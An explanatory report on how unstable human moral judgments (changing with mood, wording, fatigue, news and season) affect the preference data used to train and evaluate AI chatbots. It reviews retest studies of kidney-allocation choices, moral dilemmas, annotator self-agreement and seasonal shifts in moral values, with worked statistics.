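# Unstable Moral Judgments in AI Training Data: Season, Mood, Fatigue, Framing and Events

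## What a moral rating is assumed to measure

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to make moral judgments, such as how harmful a request is, which of two replies handles a painful subject better, or whether a decision is fair. The companies train new models on those judgments and test finished models against them. A judgment is unstable if the same person would judge the same case differently on another day, in another mood, at the end of a long shift, in another season, after a shocking news story, or with different wording. Training datasets rarely contain more than one answer from the same person to the same question, so researchers usually can't tell from the data whether an answer reflects a conviction or a passing influence.

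In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers poorly predicted the later ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the data used to train today's chatbots has the same problem. They say developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference at all before working out how to combine people's answers.

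In this report, *raters* are the people who make the judgments (some sources call them annotators, labelers or participants). An *item* is whatever a rater judges, such as a case, a prompt or a pair of answers. A *preference dataset* is a collection of these ratings or choices.

### From a click to a trained model

The classic way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model already trained on a large amount of text and some example answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Suppose a user asks for help reading a partner's private messages. Answer A declines and suggests talking to the partner, answer B explains how to get into the phone, and the rater picks A. A choice between two answers is the standard form, but some projects allow a tie, have raters rank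 four answers, or ask for a score instead. Raters for PluriHarms, a research dataset, score the harm in each prompt from 0 to 100.

No rater can read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for the raters. This *reward model* is usually a language model that they have altered to output one number per answer, and it learns by predicting the clicks. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for contests between pairs, connects the numbers with the clicks. Write a for the score of answer A and b for the score of answer B. Then:

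P(rater picks A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the longer form of the formula. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(a) gives the shorter form, which shows that only the difference between the scores matters.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that about 69% of raters will pick A (1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability, which is 0.37 for A and 1.17 for B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If 69% of raters do pick A, the changes cancel out and the difference stays at 0.8.

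The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people assess the quality of AI answers, both methods are now standard.

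At least three different situations could produce the figure of 69 in 100. There could be 69 people who would always pick A and 31 who would always pick B. All 100 people could waver, so that each would pick A about 69 times if they faced the choice 100 times. Or the developer may have collected half the data in a month when everybody picked A and half in a month when only 38 in 100 did. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.8 in all three cases.

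The same formula applies to moral choices that don't involve chatbots. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They scored each patient with a weighted sum of eight features, such as child dependents, years of life gained and past violent crimes, using weights fitted to each participant's own choices. The difference between the two scores determined the predicted odds of choosing each patient. On their measure, a dilemma is hard for someone when that difference is close to zero. The probability of choosing either patient is then close to one half, so a small shift in the difference can change which choice is more likely.

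### The judgment behind the answer

Developers rarely write down what they take a rater's click to mean. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, they assume that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the ratings recovers the true signal where people disagree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the assumption statistically: for any pair of answers, there is supposed to be a stable probability that one beats the other, and every label is a noisy draw from it. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes each item as having a "latent strength", which the observed choices noisily reflect. Keswani and colleagues find that researchers working on moral AI also typically ask people for their moral preferences once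 and treat the answers as a fixed target.

A moral rating is assumed to measure a view the rater held before being asked. Ghafouri and colleagues think this assumption holds well enough when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already have a stable view, and can express it through the interface without distortion. A choice between a clear answer and a plainly worse one probably meets these conditions. Moral items make all three harder to meet. "Harmful" can mean illegal, cruel or merely risky, and a rater who has never thought about the case before has to answer anyway.

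In one extreme case from PRISM, a preference dataset, the same rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. People have little to judge in a greeting, so the example is weak evidence about moral ratings, but it shows that a dataset can contain scores that don't reflect any judgment.

### The parts of one rating

Suppose that one rater, on one afternoon in December, gives the request about the partner's messages a harm score of 71 out of 100. It helps to write that score as a sum:

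rating = item's value + rater's leaning + effect of the date + effect of the wording + occasion noise

71 = 60 + 8 + 5 − 6 + 4

The figures are invented, and the table gives a story for each.

| Part | What it stands for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Item's value | The average score for this request across all the raters, dates and fair wordings that the developer cares about | 60 |
| Rater's stable leaning | This rater scores most things more harshly than other people do, all year round | +8 |
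| Effect of the date | A stalking case is in the news, and raters in general have become stricter | +5 |
| Effect of the wording | The prompt has "check my partner's messages" where it could have had "spy on my partner" | −6 |
| Occasion noise | The rater slept badly and is short-tempered this afternoon | +4 |

The item's value is an average over a population, and another population would have a different average, so the value need not be a moral truth. The rater's leaning is not an error, since a person can be stricter than others for good reasons and stay that way for decades.

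*Occasion noise* is variation in one rater's answers from one occasion to the next that is unrelated to what other raters are going through. A *shared shift* is a change that moves many raters in the same direction at the same time, as the date or the news can. Working conditions might also cause one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters often work for the same few contractors, on similar schedules and with similar exposure to distressing material. They suggest that prolonged strain could make a whole workforce favour answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in RLHF data.

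Some shifts reverse, as a seasonal effect would. Others build up over time, in one rater or in many, and are called *drift*. Drift can come from boredom, or it can be *legitimate change*, in which people have reflected, learned something or revised their values. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate change and ignore changes caused by flagging attention.

The wording term can be far larger than 6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PluriHarms rater who gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to the same request worded in different technical language.

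Real ratings will not add up this neatly, because the same event can affect some questions and not others. News about stalking would move the score for the partner's messages but not the score for a question about tax fraud, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the size of the shift vary with the type of prompt. When a rater chooses between two answers, only the difference between their scores counts. A rater who is harsh about everything is harsh about both answers, so the 8 points for leaning drop out, as does any effect of the date that touches both answers equally. An influence that affects one answer more than the other remains, such as a month in which gentle replies appeal to everybody. Comparisons are therefore less vulnerable than scores to a rater's general strictness, but they give no protection against the tilt towards comforting answers that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have in mind.

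### Asking the same person twice

A single score of 71 can't be separated into its parts. Measuring occasion noise requires a *retest*, in which the same rater judges the same item again on a later occasion. Several repeats make it possible to calculate *response instability*, the share of a rater's answers to an item that differ from that rater's most common answer. A rater who sees the same pair of kidney patients ten times and picks the same patient eight times has an instability of 20% on that pair.

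Percentages like this can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, because two careless sets of labels will then match most of the time by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's *kappa*, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each label turns up. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Analysts mostly use it to compare two raters, but the arithmetic is the same for one rater's two sessions.

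Suppose a rater labels 100 requests harmful or harmless, then repeats the task two weeks later and gives 84 of them the same label. If half the labels are "harmful" each time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.34/0.50, or 0.68. If only 10 in 100 are "harmful" each time, chance would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa drops to 0.11. This low kappa reflects a real inconsistency, since only two of the ten requests first labeled harmful got that label again. James cautions, though, that kappa can behave oddly when one label is much more common than the other, and describes steadier alternatives.

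Scores from 0 to 100 need other statistics, such as the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Ordinary correlation is a poor choice because, as James notes, two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even when one is higher than the other by a constant amount. If every rater gave each item five points more in December than in June, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly.

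### Disagreement and inconsistency

Disagreement is a difference between people, whereas inconsistency is a difference between one person's answers to the same item. The two can't be told apart in a dataset where each rater answers an item only once, yet they call for opposite treatment. Averaging away a settled disagreement may silence a minority, while preserving inconsistency keeps the effects of temporary conditions, such as a rater's bad mood.

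In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) measured how often raters agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels. They took 50 texts from each of four labeling tasks, choosing texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, and had 16 crowdworkers label all of them twice, two weeks apart. On average, two raters agreed 66.7% of the time. Raters agreed with their own earlier labels only slightly more often, 74.2% of the time. For the task closest to moral judgment, deciding whether a message is offensive, agreement was 68.3% between raters and 74.4% within them. If the raters had held fixed views and differed only from one another, self-agreement would have been close to 100%. The sample is small, and raters will waver more on contentious texts than on a random selection, so 74% is not a good estimate of how stable moral ratings are in general.

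Abercrombie and colleagues propose reading the two measures together. If raters stick to their own labels but differ from one another, they probably hold different values. If they agree neither with one another nor with their own earlier labels, the item is probably ambiguous or the work careless. Raters should rarely agree with one another but not with their own earlier labels, though this could happen when a population changes its mind together, as after #MeToo. The approach is sensible, but it failed its first test as a diagnostic. Two researchers marked the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their marks did not explain the agreement figures. The researchers also agreed poorly on the marks, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

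Most datasets lack the repeat ratings needed to measure self-agreement, which is how consistently a rater judges the same item when asked again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it. Even high self-agreement doesn't establish what a rating measures. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both would be consistent on a retest, but their scores would measure different things.

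### Where human moral ratings still enter

Developers now get much of their training signal elsewhere. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer against a known solution or a test. For open-ended tasks, an AI model can judge answers using written principles, an approach that *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of getting enough human labels. Developers can also write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have an AI judge mark each answer against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this last method depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *JudgmentBench* identifies rubrics and human-style preferences as the two dominant kinds of training signal for tasks with no automatic check, which include moral questions.

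People are still involved in the process. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes training that aims at the values in a written constitution, but also reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic doesn't quantify that work in the card, so the weight of human choices in the finished model is unknown.

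Human ratings also shape the written principles. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four possible answers to value-laden prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. People and model agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI acknowledges that the AI ranker had itself been trained on human preference data, so the 80% partly reflects agreement between the participants and the people whose preferences were in that data. OpenAI also says the project's methods do not capture how principles shift over time.

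Rubrics can also bring moral ratings into the testing of models. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. In the fuller version of the resulting rubrics, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 5 from sixteen people therefore has a weight of 10, while one that a single participant added and rated 5 has a weight of 5, based on one rating on one day. The scores do track human preference to a degree. In a follow-up study, raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for chance. But any temporary influence on the original ratings is now part of a fixed weight that applies to every model tested with the rubric.

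Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be on its way out, but they argue that it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, and that using AI judges also depends on the assumption that human ratings are stable. Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI supports their view that people still do some of the judging. Part of that judging has shifted from millions of individual answers to the documents and rubrics that govern them, so there are fewer ratings and each carries more weight.

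OpenAI funded outside teams to test ways of collecting the public's views on AI behavior. Its *democratic inputs to ai grant program update* reports that many of the teams found opinion changing frequently, "even day-to-day". This could be because different people answered on different days, or just as easily because the same people changed their minds. Only asking the same people again would show which it was.

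## How often people answer the same moral question differently within days

The most detailed evidence comes from studies that asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Two research teams with some members in common had people make such choices hundreds of times over one or two weeks, and repeated some pairs of patients in every session. The task resembles the standard way of collecting ratings for AI training, in which people also pick one of two options.

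Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues ran the smaller project, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). They recruited people online and showed them 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions, five days a week for two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, but the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make these pairs hard to recognize. They analyzed only people who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

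Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three controversial. In one easy pair from the second study, patient A would gain 20 years of life and could work 30 hours a week afterwards, while patient B would gain 10 years and could not work. Almost everyone picked A. In one controversial pair, A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, but B would gain 20 years instead of 10 and could work twice as many hours. People picked A 53% of the time.

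In the second study, *response stability* (100% minus response instability) was at least 99% for each easy pair and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. The easy pairs in the first study were equally stable. Only one pair in that study turned out to be really controversial, and its stability was 89.7%.

Some people changed their answers much more often than others. For each controversial pair in the second study, 15 to 23 people never changed their answer, while a few split theirs almost evenly. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

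When people answered the 53% pair repeatedly, the average person picked the same patient 86% of the time, so most of the near-even split came from people disagreeing with each other.

### A simulated person who never wavers

Six pairs are a small sample of anyone's views, so Boerstler and colleagues also looked at the rest of the answers. They trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session. Then they had the models predict a choice for every possible pair of patients and counted how often two models of the same person agreed. In the second study, they agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average.

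Sixty answers are too few to determine a person's rule exactly, so two sessions would produce somewhat different models even if the person never changed their mind. The result therefore doesn't mean that people changed their minds about a fifth of all pairs. To measure how much the models would differ anyway, the researchers made up a fixed rule that gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer and broke ties by number of elderly dependents, then years of life gained, then obesity, then working hours. They applied this rule to the pairs each participant had seen and trained models on the resulting choices in the same way.

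Models of the simulated chooser agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. So about 11 of the 20 points by which real people fell short of full agreement could come from the shortage of data, and about 9 from people being inconsistent. In the first study, agreement was 80.9% for real people and 88.3% for the simulated chooser.

The 9 points probably overestimate the effect of inconsistency. A ranked list of rules is fairly easy to learn from 60 examples, but someone who consistently weighed five features against each other would be harder to model. A simulated chooser of that kind might have scored below 88.6%, leaving a smaller gap to attribute to inconsistency.

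Boerstler and colleagues also compared models of different people, which agreed 73.4% of the time in the second study. Two models of the same person agreed only six points more often, a difference they call surprisingly small. But they trained the models of the same person on one session each, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Models trained on less data are noisier and agree less, so the difference would probably be larger if all the models had been trained on the same amount of data.

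### More people and fewer sessions

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The results describe the 404, or 29% of those who started. People who keep coming back may well be more careful than people who drop out, in which case the true instability would be higher, but nobody measured how stable the dropouts' answers were. The sessions were also close together, about 45 hours apart on average, so all five took a little over eight days.

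Six pairs appeared twice in every session, so each person had six to ten chances to answer each one. The researchers chose pairs of varying difficulty. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In the next two, two features favored each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favored each patient. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs and was clearly lower for the two easiest.

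With so few repeats, this measure makes people look steadier than they are. It counts departures from whichever answer was more common, so it can never exceed 50%. Someone who chose all six answers by tossing a coin would usually get an uneven split, such as four to two, and would have an average instability of only 34%. The bias is small for people who rarely waver and grows with instability.

### Changed answers and changed rules

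People can answer inconsistently while following the same rule, or they can change the rule. Keswani and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases. Like Boerstler and colleagues, they fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. They then used pairs of models to predict 10,000 random choices and calculated how much the predictions agreed beyond chance, much as kappa does. They call this measure *model stability*.

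Model stability was slightly lower when more time had passed between two sessions, with a weak correlation of −0.12. The error from having only 60 answers should be the same after two days as after eight, so some people's rules probably changed a little within the week.

The researchers then divided the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| Group | Repeated answers | Session models | People | What seemed to be happening |
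|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stable | Stable | 147 | They began with a simple rule and relied more and more on their most important feature |
| C2 | Stable | Unstable | 49 | They narrowed their rule in the same way, from a more complex start |
| C3 | Unstable | Stable | 55 | They weighed many features in every session and changed their rule little |
| C4 | Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They weighed the most features and kept changing their importance |

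A split at the median always puts about half of the people on the unstable side, so the size of C4 doesn't show how common serious instability is. The two measures were also correlated at 0.65, as one would expect, since erratic answers produce erratic models even when the underlying rule doesn't change.

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations in the last column are tentative. People in C1 and C2 may have narrowed their rule because they were tired and wanted a shortcut, or because practice had taught them what they cared about. Their choices fit both explanations equally well. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated the importance of each feature. Those in C1 and C2 named more features than their choices reflected, so they may not have noticed how simple their rule had become.

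The useful evidence for C4 is that a measure of how far the weights had moved was higher there than in the other groups. The researchers cite the measure's strong rise over the sessions, but it is a running total of squared changes, so it can only go up.

### Predicting people who waver

Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict the participants' choices, as a small-scale version of what AI developers do. For each person, they trained a neural network based on the Bradley–Terry formula on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for people in C4 than for people in C1. They also trained a single language model, GPT-2, on half of everybody's answers together. Its gap between C4 and C1 was only 5 percentage points, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group, including C4.

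Part of the 0.16 is unavoidable because the answers in the test also varied unpredictably. If a person gives something other than their usual answer to a pair 14% of the time, even a model that has learned the usual answer perfectly will be wrong 14% of the time. A higher error rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model learned the wrong view.

The error rate also rose over time. The researchers trained the individual models on one session and tested them on all the later ones. In C4, the rise was significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant for those trained on the second. The rise was small: for models trained on the first session, the regression implies an increase of about four percentage points in C4 over the 240 choices that followed, and about two points in C1. The difference between the groups was around ten points from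 the beginning.

### Moral dilemmas and questionnaires

Choosing between kidney patients is an unusual task, and people might give more consistent answers to questions they have thought about before. Psychologists have also retested people on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one, and on questionnaires about general moral principles.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people the same six dilemmas in three sessions, six to eight days apart. One dilemma was whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car. People answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the dilemmas less familiar. They had usable answers from 288 people for the first two sessions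 and from 241 for all three.

The average correlation between ratings in the first two sessions was 0.66. On a typical dilemma, 49% of people gave a different rating and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The people who changed sides moved by 3.6 points on average, which is more than a small shift around the midpoint. Crossing was least common (8%) for a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five, and most common (20%) for a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poison gas from five workers to one. Slightly under half of the participants changed sides on no dilemmas, and most of the others did so on only one or two.

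The correlation between the second and third sessions was higher, at 0.74, and the share crossing the midpoint was lower, at 12%. People may have become more consistent with practice, or remembered their earlier answers.

An earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), tested 122 adults in two sessions and also found a correlation of 0.66. That correlation is for each person's average over five dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who treat their result as a replication, averaged the correlations for single dilemmas. Averaging a person's answers over several dilemmas cancels some of the noise, so the same figure implies that single judgments were less steady in the earlier study.

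*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared the same dilemma data with published data from two questionnaires made up partly of plain moral statements, such as "It's acceptable to steal food if you are starving." Answers to the dilemmas were no less stable, although dilemmas are supposed to be difficult and Rehren had hypothesized that they would be less stable. In one dataset, 127 people had answered a moral questionnaire three times, first about two and a half years apart and then about one year apart. Depending on the type of principle, 13% to 20% of answers changed sides over the longer interval and 10% to 15% over the shorter one. For the dilemmas, 14% and 12% of answers changed sides after one week.

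People don't reverse their answers far more often over years than over a week, which suggests that much of the instability is present almost at once and then grows slowly. This comparison is rough because the questions and the people were different, but another questionnaire shows the same pattern with less of that problem. In *Moralized Rationality*, which concerns whether people see relying on evidence as a moral duty, scores correlated with earlier scores at 0.75 after two months and 0.79 after four. Scores on the questionnaire in *Moral expansiveness short form* were less stable, with a correlation of 0.61 after five weeks among 307 people.

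People's attitudes to public issues tend to be steadier when they see those attitudes as moral. The difference is modest and varies by topic, and it concerns general opinions, such as whether someone is for or against gun control. A person can hold firm moral principles and still waver about a case in which two of them conflict.

### Putting the figures on one scale

The 14% from the dilemmas is the share of people who switched sides between two particular sessions, whereas the 14% from the hardest kidney pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one. Switching is more common than departing, because two answers disagree whenever exactly one of them departs from the usual one.

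Call the chance of departing q, and suppose that it is the same for everybody and that a departure on one occasion doesn't affect the next. Then:

P(two answers disagree) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

With q = 0.14, the result is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%.

In reality some people waver much more than others, and this lowers the figure. Suppose that 28% of people toss a coin each time and the other 72% never waver. The average departure rate is still 14%, but now only the coin-tossers ever disagree with themselves, and they do so half the time, which gives 14% overall. These two cases are the extremes. In general, if m is the average departure rate and s is its standard deviation between people:

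P(two answers disagree) = 2[m(1 − m) − s²]

Boerstler and colleagues report standard deviations of about 14 points for the controversial pairs. With m and s both equal to 0.14, the disagreement is about 20%. The table shows the same calculation for the other results. Ranges in the calculated figures run between the two extreme cases, except in the second row, where the range covers the three controversial pairs.

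| Questions | Departures from the usual answer | Disagreement between two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study, easy pairs | 1% or less | 2% or less (calculated) |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study, controversial pairs | 12–14% | 17–20% (calculated) |
| Keswani and colleagues, steadiest pair | 6% | 6–11% (calculated) |
| Keswani and colleagues, least steady pair | 20% | 20–32% (calculated) |
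| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, dilemmas | 8–14% (calculated) | 14% |

On this scale, people were somewhat steadier about the dilemmas than about controversial kidney pairs, at least if moves to and from the midpoint don't count. Counting them would raise the dilemma figure to 25%. The previous section's result from Abercrombie and colleagues, that crowdworkers gave a text a different label 26% of the time after two weeks, also belongs in the last column. Most of the difference between that 26% and the 14% for kidney pairs comes from how changes were counted.

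### Inattention, difficulty or a change of mind

Slips of the mouse can't account for much of this inconsistency. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues made people confirm every choice, and people went back to change it in less than 2% of cases. The researchers had also excluded people or sessions that failed attention checks, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers either. When Boerstler and colleagues excluded answers that took less than nine seconds, average stability in the second study fell only from 93.1% to 92.1%. On all three controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, with a median of eight seconds compared with six for the rest. Keswani and colleagues also found lower stability among people who took longer.

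The studies rule out rushing as the main cause more convincingly than they rule out distraction. People in C4, the least stable group, answered faster on average than people in C3, so haste may have contributed to their instability. Slow answers aren't necessarily thoughtful either, since someone may take longer because they looked up at the television halfway through a question.

There is better evidence that difficulty makes answers less stable. Difficulty seems to depend on how close the choice is rather than how much information there is to take in. The patients in one easy pair differed on five features, as they did in the controversial pairs, but answers to that pair were still 99% stable. Boerstler and colleagues also scored the two patients using each person's own weights. On controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when the scores were further apart (correlation 0.43),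 as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

The correlation could have been circular, because the fitting procedure gives small weights to someone who answers erratically, and small weights make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Keswani and colleagues found the same correlation but mention no rescaling, so their result is weaker evidence. In both projects, the contrast between easy and hard pairs doesn't depend on the weights.

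Boerstler and colleagues point out that a close call may also mean the person is indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equally good claims can pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without being inconsistent, although the patients would still want to know why the day affected the choice.

The remaining possibility is that people reconsidered and changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign of this. People who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were not consistently more likely to change their answers. At the end of the study, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but they accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings between the first two sessions. People's reports about their own reasoning are unreliable, so neither result is decisive.

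The third test was whether the changes lasted, as one would expect if people had found a good reason for them. People who switched sides between the first two sessions had nearly five times the odds of switching again by the third. In Rehren's analysis of the same data, ratings that had moved up tended to come back down, and the slope relating the two changes was −0.39.

That slope of −0.39 is close to the −0.5 expected from occasion noise alone. If each week's rating is a fixed view plus fresh noise, an unusually high rating in the second week makes the first change look like a rise and the second like a fall. If every change were permanent and unrelated to the next, the slope would be zero. In a simple mixture of the two, a slope of −0.39 means that lasting changes make up about a fifth of the variation and temporary ones the rest. The slope for the questionnaire, over much longer intervals,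 was −0.32, which implies a lasting share of about a third. Both fractions are rough because the calculation assumes that people change as much in one interval as in the next.

Changes that follow from arguments can last, whereas the spontaneous changes in Rehren's data mostly reversed. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, then a week later discussed each one with a chatbot before judging it again. The chatbot argued from moral rules with half of them and from the best overall consequences with the other half. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, with no further discussion, between three-fifths and three-quarters of the difference between the groups remained. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the conclusion they had reached with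 the chatbot. These results don't show whether an AI model should follow a lasting change of this kind.

None of these studies recorded what was different on the days when people gave an unusual answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that some participants may have been tired, drunk, in a different mood or around other people, and recommend that future retests ask about such things.

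## Whether moral values follow the time of year

When a developer averages ratings, one rater's bad mood partly cancels out another's good mood. Averaging doesn't remove a shift that all the raters share, and the season might cause such a shift. In *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024) analyzed 232,975 questionnaires that Americans filled in between 2011 and 2020, and found that support for some moral values was higher in spring and autumn than in summer and winter. The difference is small for any one person, and it could come from different people answering at different times of year.

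### Two families of values

The questionnaires came from YourMorals, a website where volunteers answer questions about morality. The main questionnaire has 30 questions, six for each of five values. Psychologists call care (not hurting others) and fairness *individualizing* values because they concern the rights of individuals. They call loyalty, authority and purity (which includes cleanliness and piety) *binding* values because these hold a group together.

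Some of the questions ask respondents to rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. Two such considerations are whether someone suffered emotionally and whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. Other questions ask whether respondents agree with a statement, such as that a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with.

Conservatives usually score higher than liberals on the binding values. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) found a gap of 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations on each binding value in its American sample. Liberals scored slightly higher on care and fairness.

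### Fitting a wave to the weeks

Hohm and colleagues averaged the answers from each week. To remove any steady rise or fall over the years, they fitted a straight line to the weekly means and kept only each week's distance from the line. They then used *harmonic regression*, which looks for a smooth, repeating wave in what remains. A common form is:

value in week t = m + a·sin(2πt/52) + b·cos(2πt/52) + c·sin(4πt/52) + d·cos(4πt/52)

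The a and b terms go through one cycle a year, and the c and d terms go through two. A computer chooses the coefficients that bring the wave closest to the weekly means. Each cycle needs both a sine and a cosine so that its peak can fall on any date. The height of the once-a-year wave is √(a² + b²), and the relative values of a and b set the date of its peak.

A wave this flexible will fit random numbers to some extent. If 52 weekly means contained only noise, four free coefficients would still "explain" about 8% of their variation on average (4/51). A more convincing test would fix the shape and timing of the wave first and then check whether new data follow it.

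Hohm and colleagues first fitted a free wave to 72,286 questionnaires from 2017 and 2018. It explained 39% of the variation in weekly means for the binding values, with peaks in March and September and low points in June and December. It explained 10% for the individualizing values.

They then fixed a wave with peaks in weeks 13 and 39 and troughs in weeks 26 and 52, and announced in advance that they would test it on eight other years. The wave fitted the binding values in seven of the eight, with standardized coefficients between 0.29 and 0.61. With a single predictor, this coefficient equals the correlation between the wave and the weekly means. It was 0.38 for all ten years together, so the wave accounts for about 14% of the variation in those means (0.38 squared). A different questionnaire about the same values produced a similar pattern.

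The exception was 2019, when the coefficient was 0.01. Hohm and colleagues don't explain this in their article. If the true coefficient had been 0.38 every year and the weeks were independent, the chance of a year that flat in a decade would be only about one in 40. The cycle may therefore be stronger in some years than in others, which would be odd if it depended only on daylight or the holiday calendar. Still, all eight coefficients were positive, which would happen only once in 256 times if each were equally likely to be positive or negative.

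The individualizing values showed no consistent cycle. Their coefficient for the decade was 0.05, and only one of the eight new years produced a significant fit. In 2012 the values moved in the opposite direction, and the result was close to significant. A small cycle is still possible, since the margin of error around 0.05 extends to about 0.14, and the coefficients for 2015 to 2020 were all positive.

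### The size of the effect on one person

When Hohm and colleagues analyzed individual answers instead of weekly means, the coefficient for the binding values fell from 0.38 to 0.08, though both figures describe the same cycle. People vary so widely in how much they value loyalty or purity that the seasonal effect is small by comparison in individual answers. Averaging hundreds of people removes most of this variation but leaves the seasonal effect, because it is the same for everyone who answers that week.

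The coefficient of 0.08 is in standard deviations of the wave. A sine wave's standard deviation is its height divided by √2, so:

height of the wave = 0.08 × √2 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

peak to trough = 2 × 0.113 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations

share of individual variance = 0.08² ≈ 0.6%

A typical person in late March would therefore score about 0.23 standard deviations higher than a typical person in late June. This is a third to a half of the gap between conservatives and liberals in Vartanova and colleagues' sample. The difference is noticeable between two groups but too small to reveal much about any one person. Hohm told Nautilus, in *Our Morals Change with the Seasons* (2024), that people shouldn't imagine themselves changing from rule followers into nonconformists.

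AI developers often collect a yes or no instead of a score. Suppose raters say "unacceptable" whenever their disapproval passes some threshold, disapproval follows a bell curve, and the whole curve moves with the season as much as the binding values do. The season's effect on the share of "unacceptable" answers then depends on how divided people are to begin with.

| "Unacceptable" on average over the year | At the seasonal peak | At the seasonal trough |
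|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% | 34% | 26% |
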